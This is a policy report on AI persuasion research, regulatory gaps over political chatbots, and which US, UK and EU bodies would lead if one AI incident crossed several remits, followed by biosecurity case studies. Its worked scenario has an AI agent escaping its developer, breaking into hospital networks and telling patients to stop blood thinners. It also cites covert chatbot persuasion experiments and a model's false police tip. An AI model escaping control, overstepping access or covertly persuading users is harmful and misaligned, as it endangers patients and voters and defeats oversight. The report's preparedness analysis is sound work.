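Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later found, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, that AI models were more persuasive than elite debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9 points. The advantage over debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length. The people being persuaded could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

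Models can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that a conversation with a model raised the share of people who signed a real petition by an average of 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The conversations mostly mobilised people who already sympathised with the cause, and the approaches that changed the most minds were not the ones that produced the most signatures.

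In all these studies, researchers paid people to have the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. The researchers gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot, which covertly argued against some users' views of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, those users' opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much.

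Four in ten people in the stealth group never encountered the argument, even though the researchers had added features to encourage conversations about the economy. Those who did usually got a sentence or two. This is good evidence that the earlier studies overstate what a chatbot can do covertly, but the study covers only one issue, and the researchers deliberately kept their instruction mild.

### What happened to the American units

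| Unit | Job | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FBI Foreign Influence Task Force | Investigated foreign operations and shared findings with states and platforms | Attorney General Pam Bondi ordered its closure in February 2025 |
| State Department hub on foreign information manipulation (R/FIMI) | Countered foreign propaganda, as successor to the Global Engagement Center | Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed it in April 2025 |
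| CISA's disinformation staff | Monitored foreign campaigns aimed at elections | More than a dozen reportedly lost their posts, as part of the agency's wider cuts |
| Foreign Malign Influence Center | Brought together intelligence on foreign influence | Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, scaled it back in August 2025 and moved its work to other offices |

Some of the work continued. In May 2026 two intelligence officials began jointly coordinating work on election threats, and they told Congress that the existing procedure for notifying people about foreign interference still applied (The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats*). The NSA also named an election lead, according to CNN. But in a July letter, House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026) complained that a legally required report on election threats, due by 7 May, had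 not arrived. The committee had received only one staff-level briefing.

After Congress received a classified assessment in October, two senior Democrats told reporters that Russia was trying to harm their party before the November midterms, and that no country seemed to be trying to tamper with votes (Matishak, 2026, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*). They also said they had better access to information under the new intelligence chief, Jay Clayton (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*). By then, deepfake videos of celebrities telling Americans not to vote for Democrats had been appearing for weeks, and US intelligence blamed Russia (Meduza, 2026, *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans*).

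So the agencies could still detect foreign campaigns but were less able to warn election officials. The channels for these warnings were at their weakest since 2016, according to a CNN story quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026).

### Were the units censors?

The administration's main argument is that units set up to watch foreigners ended up influencing what Americans could say. The *Fact Sheet* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) alleges, for example, that the Foreign Malign Influence Center's predecessor coordinated with Twitter, Facebook and Google on their responses to an October 2020 *New York Post* story about Hunter Biden's laptop. The laptop later proved to be genuine. Twitter blocked links to the story weeks before the presidential election, so if officials contributed to that decision, they affected the election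 they were trying to protect.

Foreign propaganda works by getting Americans to repeat it, so officials who track it inevitably track American speech too. Social media companies depend on the government's goodwill and may treat a polite warning from the FBI as an order. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2024 that the Biden administration had repeatedly pressured Meta to remove posts about Covid-19. People who believe that officials abused this influence have good reason to want the units that track foreign propaganda closed, because new guidelines would only work if the same officials followed them.

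ODNI also argues that the center was redundant, because two other intelligence offices already monitored foreign influence, and that scaling it back would save at least $7 million a year. The October assessment gives some support to the claim of redundancy.

Critics dispute the censorship claims. Global Engagement Center officials denied silencing Americans, and Defense One (2025) reports that there is no evidence that they did. Just Security argues that the Foreign Malign Influence Center never recommended censoring a source or told citizens what to believe. The laptop episode also took place during Trump's first term, yet ODNI cites it as evidence of censorship by the previous administration. In 2024, the Supreme Court threw out the main case about official pressure on platforms because the plaintiffs could not show that officials had caused the removal of their posts. It did not decide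 whether officials had gone too far.

Critics also object to the loss of the center, which the Alliance for Securing Democracy describes as the last federal body dedicated to tracking foreign influence. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) argues that the federal center's duties are now fragmented across several offices. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish national security think tank, also called the reduction ill-advised (FDD, 2025), so the objections do not come only from the left. Senator Mark Warner asked how a warning would now get from the intelligence agencies to local election officials.

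The harm from the closures is hard to measure because, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* points out, nobody can isolate the effect of an influence operation on an election. But the fear of censorship is a much stronger reason to restrict contact between officials and platforms than to stop analysing foreign campaigns or warning county election clerks. The administration could fairly reply that public warnings are political too, since blaming Russia for a video discredits the Americans who share it. But in October the public heard the warning from two Democrats, whom Republican voters had less reason to believe than a neutral official.

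Just Security adds that the law does not allow the center to be formally closed until 2028. Until then, it has legal authority but little capacity to use it.

### The American commissions and the First Amendment

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) regulates campaign money. It enforces the ban on foreign spending in elections and requires many political adverts to show who paid for them. In 2024 it decided that its existing rule against impersonating another campaign covers AI, and declined to write a new one. For much of 2025 it lacked the quorum it needs to make most decisions.

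The Federal Communications Commission covers broadcasting and telephones. It ruled in 2024 that the law on robocalls applies to AI-generated voices, and fined the consultant behind a fake call from Joe Biden $6 million. Some of its rules also apply to automated texts, which campaigns now write with AI, sometimes to persuade voters (CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*). The commission has no general authority over what a chatbot tells a user on a website or app.

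The FTC can act against deceptive practices in commerce, such as a chatbot that tricks customers into a subscription, but this power is a poor fit for political argument. States have gone further on individual harm. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to make clear that the chatbot is not human when a user might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

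The First Amendment limits all of these bodies, and it protects most false political statements. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, one of them on free speech grounds. Foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights, so Congress can ban them from spending on American elections. But Americans have a right to receive foreign political material, which the Supreme Court recognised in a 1965 case about communist propaganda sent by post.

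US courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech. In a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge declined in May 2025 to treat them as protected at that early stage of the case. Political answers would have a stronger claim to protection than the conversations in that case, and a company could argue that it has a right to decide what views its product expresses.

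### Britain's limits on political content

The Defending Democracy Taskforce brings together ministers, intelligence agencies and police to deal with foreign interference and threats to politicians. It coordinates other bodies and has no regulatory powers of its own.

Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires social media and search services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, including foreign interference under the National Security Act. Ofcom can fine companies up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. But the Act does not impose a general duty to remove lawful falsehoods shown to adults, because Parliament dropped a plan for rules on "legal but harmful" content after objections about free speech.

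The Act was also written with posts and search results in mind. Ofcom says it covers chatbots that search the web or let users share content with each other, but that some one-to-one chatbots fall outside it. In February 2026, ministers said they would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. This would help against fraud or encouragement of suicide, but it wouldn't cover persuading an adult to vote for a different party, because that is legal.

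The Electoral Commission oversees campaign finance and requires digital campaign material to show who is behind it. It does not judge whether a political claim is true. When manipulation costs users money, the Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies for misleading or aggressive commercial practices.

AISI has unusual expertise in persuasion. Its staff helped write the *Science* study and both of the 2026 papers by Hackenburg's group. However, no British regulator has a general power to act on AISI's findings.

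### The EU's wider powers

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate. The Commission can demand data from them and fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. It opened a case against TikTok in December 2024 after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election. ChatGPT's search feature passed 45 million monthly users in the EU in 2025, so the Commission has grounds to designate it as a large search engine. It is less clear whether the Act would cover conversations in which ChatGPT does not search.

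The AI Act bans some manipulative systems outright. The ban, in force since February 2025, applies when a system meets all of these conditions:

- it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
- it appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision
- the person decides something they would not otherwise have decided
- the decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm

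A related ban protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. National authorities enforce both bans in most cases, but the AI Office enforces them for many systems that a company builds on its own model.

The Act also classifies systems intended to influence an election or people's voting behaviour as high-risk, but those rules will not apply until December 2027. Under the Code of Practice, developers already have to assess the risk of large-scale harmful manipulation.

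The Commission presented the European Democracy Shield in November 2025. It is a plan rather than a law, and it adds no power over AI developers. It includes a network of fact-checkers and a European Centre for Democratic Resilience, where member states can share warnings about foreign campaigns. Participation in the centre is voluntary.

European law permits these measures because the European Convention on Human Rights allows restrictions on speech that are necessary in a democratic society. Critics of the Digital Services Act, including the US government, call it censorship. The danger of censorship is real, since the Commission is a political body and could be tempted to treat criticism of the EU as a risk to public debate. Courts can review its decisions, but a ruling would probably come only after the election affected.

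### A chatbot that favours one party

A company secretly instructs its popular chatbot to describe one party more favourably than the others whenever a user brings up politics. It publishes no posts or adverts, and no foreign government is involved.

| Body | Possible reason to act | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Election Commission | Undeclared spending, or an illegal contribution if a campaign was involved | It would have to treat ordinary product costs as election spending |
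| FTC | The company advertised the chatbot as neutral | No obvious case if it made no such promise |
| Electoral Commission | Undeclared campaign spending | The rules were designed for public campaign material |
| UK and EU data protection authorities | The chatbot inferred users' political opinions without a lawful basis | It need not infer anything if it favours the same party with everyone |
| National authorities under the AI Act | Banned manipulation | They would have to show that a changed vote is a significant harm |
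| AI Office | The developer failed to reduce a systemic risk | It has to suspect a problem first |

The AI Office has the best chance of finding out what happened, because it can demand documents and access to the model. The FEC could investigate a complaint, but people are unlikely to complain about a bias they haven't noticed. CAISI's mandate covers influence only when it comes through foreign adversaries' systems.

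Researchers could detect the bias without any legal power by repeatedly asking the chatbot the same political questions and comparing its answers over time. Users might also notice. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the stealth group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it. The risk of losing users gives companies a commercial reason not to bias their chatbots, though the risk is smaller for a company with few competitors.

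The effect on elections is probably small. When Velez and colleagues treated their basic income question as a ballot, eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved the result by about one percentage point, which could decide a close election, but the true effect could have been zero. Opportunities for such persuasion are also limited, since only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

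People who ask a chatbot for a recommendation may be easier to influence because they have invited its opinion. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reports that chatbots have recommended candidates and got basic facts about voting wrong. Chatbots can do this without being secretly instructed to, in which case there may be no campaign spending to declare and no deliberate deception to punish.

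### Is a deliberate gap a mismatch?

On the definition used here, the risk is orphaned in the US, because no body can set conditions on a chatbot's political answers or stop them. Reorganising agencies would not change that. The First Amendment would prevent even a powerful new AI regulator from ordering a company to make its chatbot less partisan, so this is more accurately a limit on government than a failure to assign responsibility.

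A good argument for that limit is that a regulator of political answers would work for a government that wants to win the next election, and might find bias mostly in chatbots that criticise it. But the limit leaves decisions about those answers to AI companies. Hackenburg and colleagues warn in their study of expert persuaders that companies could gain influence by choosing which positions their models will argue for. Voters can remove a government, but they can only respond to a chatbot by no longer using it, and they would first have to know what it is doing.

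The US has also given up measures that the First Amendment allows. The amendment makes it hard for the government to stop political speech, but less hard to require factual disclosures, such as whether a company has instructed its chatbot to favour a candidate. Courts might still strike down a badly drafted disclosure rule. The amendment does not prevent the government from studying foreign campaigns and publishing its findings, or intelligence agencies from warning election officials. The weakness of those channels in 2026 was a policy choice that a later administration could reverse.

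## Who leads when one incident crosses several remits?

In the US, the UK and the EU, the kind of emergency determines who leads the response. Governments plan for cyberattacks, disease outbreaks and failures of essential services, but none of the main published plans treats an AI system acting outside its operator's control as a separate kind of emergency. If such a system caused several kinds of harm at once, officials would have to use several plans that sometimes put different people in charge.

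### How each jurisdiction chooses a leader

| Arrangement | When it applies | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| US: Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41, 2016) | A cyber incident likely to do demonstrable harm to the country | The FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), each for one part |
| US: National Response Framework (2019) | Any disaster that needs a coordinated federal response | The Secretary of Homeland Security coordinates, and one department leads on each type of help |
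| US: Biological Incident Annex (2023) | An outbreak, whether natural, accidental or deliberate | The health department for medical matters, the FBI for any criminal investigation |
| UK: lead government department and COBR | An emergency that needs central government | The department responsible for the sector or hazard |
| EU: Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR, 2018 rules) | A crisis that needs political coordination between member states | The country holding the Council's rotating presidency |
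| EU: cyber crisis blueprint (2025) | A cyber incident too big for one member state, or with a significant impact on at least two | National authorities, working through EU networks |

President Obama's directive PPD-41 splits the federal response to a serious cyber incident into three jobs. The FBI investigates and pursues whoever is behind it, CISA helps victims protect and repair their systems, and ODNI provides intelligence. The three form a coordination group, as they did in December 2020 after Russian hackers broke into federal agencies through SolarWinds software. The group gets no new legal powers. Disagreements go to the National Security Council, whose staff the Trump administration cut heavily in May 2025.

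The National Response Framework covers disasters of all kinds and divides federal help into 15 functions. For example, the health department leads on medical care, and Homeland Security coordinates public information.

These US plans all still appear to be in force, although President Trump ordered a review of federal preparedness and response policy in March 2025. PPD-41 was written with hackers in mind, but it defines a cyber incident by the threat to computers and data, so it can apply even if no human attacked anything. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for adding AI to existing incident response doctrine. Ten months later, at a NIST workshop, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) still used that passage to describe the problem.

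The UK aims to have one department in charge. If nobody is sure which department should lead, the Cabinet Office decides. In a serious emergency, ministers and officials meet in COBR, a committee named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. The prime minister or the lead department's minister usually chairs it. COBR has no legal powers of its own, so each minister has to use their department's powers.

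In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England. The National Audit Office found that the health department had a plan for a cyberattack but had not tested it locally, and that it was not immediately clear who should lead the response. Some hospitals called the police, while others reported to various NHS bodies.

The EU's arrangements help governments work together but don't put anyone in command of them. The Council presidency (held by Ireland until the end of 2026) uses the IPCR to bring together member states, the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service. The IPCR can start with shared situation reports and move up to crisis meetings that prepare decisions for ministers. The cyber blueprint is a non-binding Council recommendation. Technical teams share details through one network and crisis managers coordinate through another, EU-CyCLONe, while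 ministers can use the IPCR.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The US does have one new coordinating body specifically for AI. President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Four officials lead it:

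- Jay Clayton, Director of National Intelligence, who chairs it
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, director of the federal personnel office

Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, as Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. None of the six runs a body that restores hospital networks or treats patients. CISA's reported absence matters because PPD-41 gives it one of the three main jobs in a cyber emergency.

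The Force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). It can still be effective if its members use their own agencies' powers. For example, Ferguson's commission can demand documents from companies, and a company that ignored Michael might worry about its defence contracts.

At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the Force adopted a charter giving it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the three subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". These correspond to three of the four threat models and omit persuasion.

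The meeting did not cover new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Clayton and Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, were to run a working group on a voluntary accord that AI executives had signed in September. Trump has called the accord "morally binding".

Michael's task, the most relevant to emergencies, is to build a system through which AI companies warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). But the voluntary guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published a day after the meeting also asks companies to notify the government. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that the guidance creates channels to those three agencies and that the two efforts differ in scope.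 The Force is interested in many kinds of incident, while the guidance concentrates on agents that break their operators' limits. An agent that broke into a hospital's computer systems would still fall under both.

None of these accounts puts the Force in command during an emergency. It might still end up in command because its name includes "AI" and it has the president's attention.

### One incident in three systems

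Suppose an AI developer uses one of its own agents to maintain software for hospitals. The agent escapes the developer's control and enters hospital networks in the US, England, France and Belgium, where staff lose access to patient records. It also uses the hospitals' messaging systems to tell patients to stop taking their blood thinners. For a day everyone blames criminals, and then the developer realises its agent is responsible.

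In the table, "inferred" marks a step that no plan or law clearly settles. The other entries follow from the plans, existing law or the official guidance.

| Step | US | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital makes its first report | FBI, CISA or health department (inferred) | Health department, within 72 hours | National response team, within 24 hours |
| Developer reports its agent | NIST, NSA and CISA, voluntarily | AISI or NCSC, voluntarily (inferred) | AI Office, within 2 days under the Code of Practice |
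| Someone leads on restoring networks | CISA | Health department, with NCSC advice | National cyber authorities |
| Someone leads on patient safety | Health department | Health department | National health ministries |
| Someone corrects the false advice | Health department, with Homeland Security coordinating (inferred) | Health department (inferred) | National health ministries (inferred) |
| Someone leads on stopping the agent | FBI at first, then unclear (inferred) | A department the Cabinet Office chooses (inferred) | National authorities, with the AI Office dealing with the developer (inferred) |
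| Someone coordinates the whole response | National Security Council (inferred) | COBR | Irish presidency, if the IPCR is activated |

The hospitals and the developer would report to different bodies. Under PPD-41, whichever federal agency hears of a cyber incident first must quickly tell the others that need to know, which helps if an American hospital calls the wrong one. But the hospitals' first reports would describe what looks like ransomware, while the developer would report a missing AI agent, and someone has to notice that these are the same event. In the US that could be CISA, which might receive both reports. In the EU a national response team would have to compare reports with the AI Office, and in the UK nobody could be sure of getting the developer's report.

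**The hospitals.** The plans cover this step best, because the hospitals need much the same help whether a criminal or an AI agent locked them out. But officials' power to give orders varies a lot. CISA can only advise a private American hospital. The UK health secretary can direct much of the NHS in England, but Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health services. French and Belgian authorities can give binding instructions to hospitals that their cyber security laws cover.

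Correcting the false advice is urgent, since a patient who stops taking a blood thinner can have a stroke within days. In the US, the National Response Framework puts the health department in charge of medical matters and Homeland Security in charge of coordinating public information. PPD-41 also gives the cyber agencies a role, and they may want to say little during the investigation. The Biological Incident Annex probably would not apply, because there is no pathogen.

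The UK's health department has the medical expertise, but the culture department is now responsible for online disinformation. Ministers would probably treat false text messages to patients as a health matter. At EU level, the 2022 regulation on serious cross-border health threats covers threats of biological, chemical, environmental or unknown origin. It might cover such messages at first, as a threat of unknown origin, but not once officials had found the cause.

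**The agent.** The clearest conflict over leadership would come on the second day. The FBI leads the American investigation under PPD-41, and ODNI supports it. But Clayton, the head of ODNI, also chairs the Super Intelligence Force, so he could reasonably think he should manage an incident caused by AI. CAISI knows more than either agency about how models behave, but it has no role under PPD-41 because CAISI did not exist when the directive was issued in 2016.

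In the UK, the health department would lead at first because hospitals are affected. If the agent then moved on to banks, the Cabinet Office would have a stronger case for leading, since it is now responsible for AISI and AI strategy. The Cabinet Office would also decide who leads, which is probably the quickest way to settle the matter, though officials might hesitate to take a crisis away from a department midway.

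The UK also has a last resort that most discussions of AI leave out. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make temporary emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which includes disruption to health services. Ministers could plausibly use such regulations to order a data centre to shut down the agent. No government has used this power, and ministers would have to show that existing law was not enough. Parliament has to approve the regulations within a week, and they lapse after 30 days.

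The Irish presidency could call a meeting on the EU response within hours, but France and Belgium would each still control their national response. If France wanted to disconnect a cloud provider that Belgian hospitals needed, the two governments could discuss it through the IPCR, which has no procedure for overruling either of them.

### What exercises and studies have found

European officials have already practised for something close to this incident. In June 2022 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, ran an exercise with more than 800 participants from 29 countries. The scenario began with manipulated laboratory results and an attack on hospital networks, and grew into an EU-wide crisis. The exercise is encouraging for the hospital part of the response, but it took place months before ChatGPT came out, so it provides little evidence of how officials would handle an incident caused by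 an AI agent.

In 2024, CISA held two exercises with companies on AI security incidents, and it used what it learned to write a guide to voluntary information sharing, published in January 2025. Smaller exercises are easy to run. For example, In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. A team can learn in an hour that it doesn't know whom to call, but it can't test in that time whether a hospital can work without its records for a week.

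In RAND's *Infinite Potential* games, players took the part of senior American officials facing large cyberattacks of unclear origin, with AI agents as a possible cause. Their choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. That fits the worked incident, where the cause changes on the second day and the leader may change with it. RAND's study of loss of control recommends agreeing in advance how developers should escalate a warning to government. Both studies rest on scenarios and expert judgement, since nobody has yet had to manage a loss-of-control emergency on this scale.

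The most detailed American proposals come from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Egan, Michaels and Withers, in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, published in November 2025, found that expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies, and that voluntary information sharing already faced hurdles and would probably prove insufficient. They wanted CAISI to lead on AI risks across government, with a working group under the White House science office and the National Security Council handling national security. They also recommended:

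- contingency plans for particular AI scenarios
- AI companies' help in updating CISA's incident response playbooks
- regular exercises with companies and non-profits
- a review after each serious incident

The administration has since chosen a different structure, in which an intelligence chief leads the Force and neither CAISI nor CISA is among its announced leaders. Egan and colleagues don't fully settle who should be in command either. The agency that leads on understanding AI risk is not necessarily the one that should run an emergency, and CAISI would be a strange choice because it has a small staff and no power to give orders.

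More recent work suggests that preparation is still at an early stage. More than 400 people attended the May 2026 workshop where Raunak and Cihon presented. Afterwards, NIST planned to update its general guidance on cyber incidents and to look at new resources for model developers. Leiserson (2026) asked Congress to "shore up our institutions" in *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, his testimony to two House Oversight subcommittees. He drew on three recent cyber incidents and one technology outage, which shows that a country can need an emergency response even when nobody has attacked it.

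In the UK, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, warned in June 2024 that the science department lacked a central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents, and proposed a national reporting system. Without one, COBR may first hear of a hospital emergency without learning that AI was involved, and AISI's specialists could arrive a day late.

### Why a warning may not reach the people who need it

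Intelligence agencies may know things about an escaped agent that a hospital doesn't, such as which servers it has used before. But most hospital IT staff have no security clearance, and an agency may not want to reveal how it found out. Agencies usually write a short unclassified version that gives the technical details and leaves out the source. This works well for a list of suspicious internet addresses, but less well if the important fact is that a model can do something its developer thought it couldn't, because that fact may itself be classified.

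Cyber defenders have a simpler system for sensitive but unclassified information. They label each document with a colour or the word "clear" to show who may see it. NIST, NSA and CISA marked their October guidance "clear", so anyone can share it. Labels like these could help a response team pass a developer's warning to hospitals quickly, if the developer agreed to the label.

Developers may fear that a candid report will be used against them, as banks may when deciding whether to report a flaw to Gold Eagle. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want a record of what failed, and of what engineers knew and when. He mentions a recommendation from GovAI, an AI governance research centre, to find ways to encourage candid, early reports. Protecting reports from use in court would probably make them more candid, but could make it harder for injured patients to get compensation.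 A compromise might be to protect the report but leave the underlying records available to courts.

Legal protection won't fix late detection. Anthropic's model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police in July 2026, but the company didn't detect it until late September and told the police in early October. A rule requiring a report within 24 hours of discovery would have shortened that delay of more than two months by only a few days.

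Sharing intelligence between countries is also restricted. Intelligence services normally need permission from whoever supplied a secret before passing it on. If the NSA warned GCHQ about the agent, GCHQ would have to ask before telling France, even if French hospitals were the next target. The AI Office depends on member states for intelligence, and its officials would need clearances to receive it.

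Britain's close intelligence relationship with the US does not remove the problem. In September, the White House asked developers to hold back new models from AISI. British testers might also need an American licence to access the escaped agent's model if the Commerce Department imposed another export-control order like the one against Fable 5. Commerce could grant a licence quickly, but someone would have to think to request it during the emergency.

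## What do coordination failures in biosecurity teach?

Biosecurity, the work of preventing harm from dangerous pathogens, has for decades had much the same institutional problem as AI. Many agencies share the job, disease can spread faster than they can consult each other, and the rules often don't cover private laboratories. Official inquiries into five failures in the US and the UK found gaps that someone had usually pointed out beforehand. Most of the reforms that lasted were backed by a law and a budget.

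### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI ran the criminal investigation, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gave health advice. The Environmental Protection Agency cleaned up the Senate offices, and the Postal Service was responsible for the buildings the letters had passed through.

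An aide to Senator Tom Daschle opened one of the letters on 15 October. Capitol staff got tests and antibiotics straight away, but the Washington sorting centre that had handled the letter stayed open until 21 October, and two of its workers died. The Postal Service relied on the CDC to tell it whether to close the building, and the CDC did not think that a sealed envelope could infect postal workers. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, concluded that health agencies had underestimated the risk. The delay was mainly an error of judgement, since the Postal Service could lawfully have closed the building at any time. But it had no expertise of its own with which to question the CDC's advice.

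The mismatch was clearer in the FBI's search for the source. Since 1997, laboratories had needed to register with the government if they sent or received anthrax, but not if they only kept it, so investigators had no complete list of places to look. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Research Council committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

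Congress closed this information gap within a year. A 2002 law extended registration to everyone who holds a listed pathogen or toxin and added the FBI checks that the Select Agent Program still uses.

### Laboratories without a single overseer

The anthrax attack also led the US to build many more high-containment laboratories, where researchers study pathogens that can seriously harm or kill people. GAO told Congress that each agency decided how much capacity it needed and built what Congress would fund. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) recommended that the National Security Advisor name a single body to assess how many laboratories the country needed and their combined risks. That body would also develop national standards for designing and running them.

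GAO's argument about total risk follows from simple probability. Suppose, for illustration, that each laboratory has a one in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year, independently of the others. With the 1,362 laboratories registered in 2008, the chance of at least one accident in a year would be 1 − 0.9999¹³⁶², or about 12.7%. With the 1,495 registered in 2010, it would be about 13.9%, even though no individual laboratory had become more dangerous. An inspector who visits one laboratory at a time would have no reason to notice the increase.

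The lack of standards had practical effects too. At a new CDC laboratory for the most dangerous pathogens, builders on a neighbouring site cut a grounding cable, and managers found out only when they investigated a power failure. Local building codes had not required anyone to monitor the cable. In the UK, a central body had to approve or license new high-containment laboratories, according to The Scientist's coverage of GAO's findings.

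The White House rejected the main recommendation. According to a follow-up, GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013), the National Security Advisor's staff replied that assigning resources to a single body was "not in the best interests of U.S. national security" and did not explain why. Officials at OSTP, the White House science office, told GAO they thought one government-wide evaluation would be too broad and cumbersome, and they disputed that the number of laboratories or the overall risk was growing.

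The disagreement was real, since officials who already had specialist inspectors might reasonably not want another layer of review. But the specialists could not answer GAO's question about the total, because no agency was responsible for finding out. In 2013 OSTP did accept two milder recommendations, to assess biodefence research needs periodically and to examine whether national standards were necessary. GAO later testified that the US still had not named a single responsible body.

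### Crimson Contagion and the leadership of the Covid-19 response

From January to August 2019, the US health department ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion, in which federal agencies, states and hospitals responded to an imaginary influenza pandemic that was expected to make 110 million Americans ill and kill 586,000. According to Pulse Uganda, agencies "jockeyed over who was in charge", and state officials and hospitals struggled to find out what equipment was available. The October 2019 draft report on the exercise found that participants "lacked clarity" on federal agencies' roles, according to a *New York Times* investigation relayed by Raw Story (2020).

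The real pandemic began about three months later. On 29 January 2020 the White House announced a task force under the health secretary, Alex Azar. Vice President Mike Pence took charge of it four weeks later, and in mid-March the Federal Emergency Management Agency took over coordinating the response. Meanwhile, states competed with each other and with the federal government for masks and ventilators. Several bodies could claim to lead, and the rules for choosing among them did not work in practice.

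Three months was too short to fix much, so it would be unfair to blame the confusion on officials who ignored that one draft. But the draft was marked "not to be disclosed", which kept the warning from people outside government who might have pressed for a decision. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) became public only in September 2020, through a freedom of information request.

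In January 2022 GAO added the health department's leadership of public health emergencies to its list of high-risk government programmes. Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness later that year. By mid-2025 the office had almost no staff, although the law that created it remained in force.

### The laboratory in Reedley

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in the Californian city of Reedley, noticed a garden hose sticking out of a supposedly vacant warehouse. Inside she found laboratory equipment, thousands of vials and about 1,000 mice. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab* describes what happened when local officials asked for help.

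| Body | What it could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| City and county | Inspect under a court warrant, order a clean-up | Did both, with little expertise in pathogens |
| FBI | Investigate a suspected biological weapon | Closed its inquiry after about two months because it believed there were no weapons of mass destruction |
| CDC | Enforce the rules on listed agents and imported pathogens | Visited in May 2023, read the labels, and tested nothing |
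| Food and Drug Administration | Investigate fraudulent medical tests | Led the case that ended in the operator's arrest |

The CDC's list of at least 20 potentially infectious agents included HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, but it relied on what the operators had written on the vials. Many other vials had coded labels or none. Local officials said the CDC refused to test the samples even after they offered to pay. During the clean-up in July, they reported finding a freezer labelled "Ebola" and emailed the CDC that afternoon. Because a court order had set them a deadline, they destroyed the contents before the CDC answered the next morning, and nobody can now establish what the laboratory held.

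The CDC told Newsweek that the committee's account contained numerous inaccuracies and that the agency had no authority to investigate or seize samples on its own. It may have lacked the power to seize samples, but the city was offering them, and the committee found no law that stopped the CDC from testing them. If the committee is correct, a willing official could have acted, and this part of the failure was bad judgement when it was unclear what the CDC was allowed to do.

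The laboratory's existence reflected a mismatch in federal oversight. No federal body monitors privately funded laboratories outside the programme for listed agents, and the laboratory's operators had bought many of their pathogens from reputable American suppliers. Americans must show identification to buy certain cold medicines because criminals can turn the ingredients into methamphetamine, but no similar federal rule covers most pathogens.

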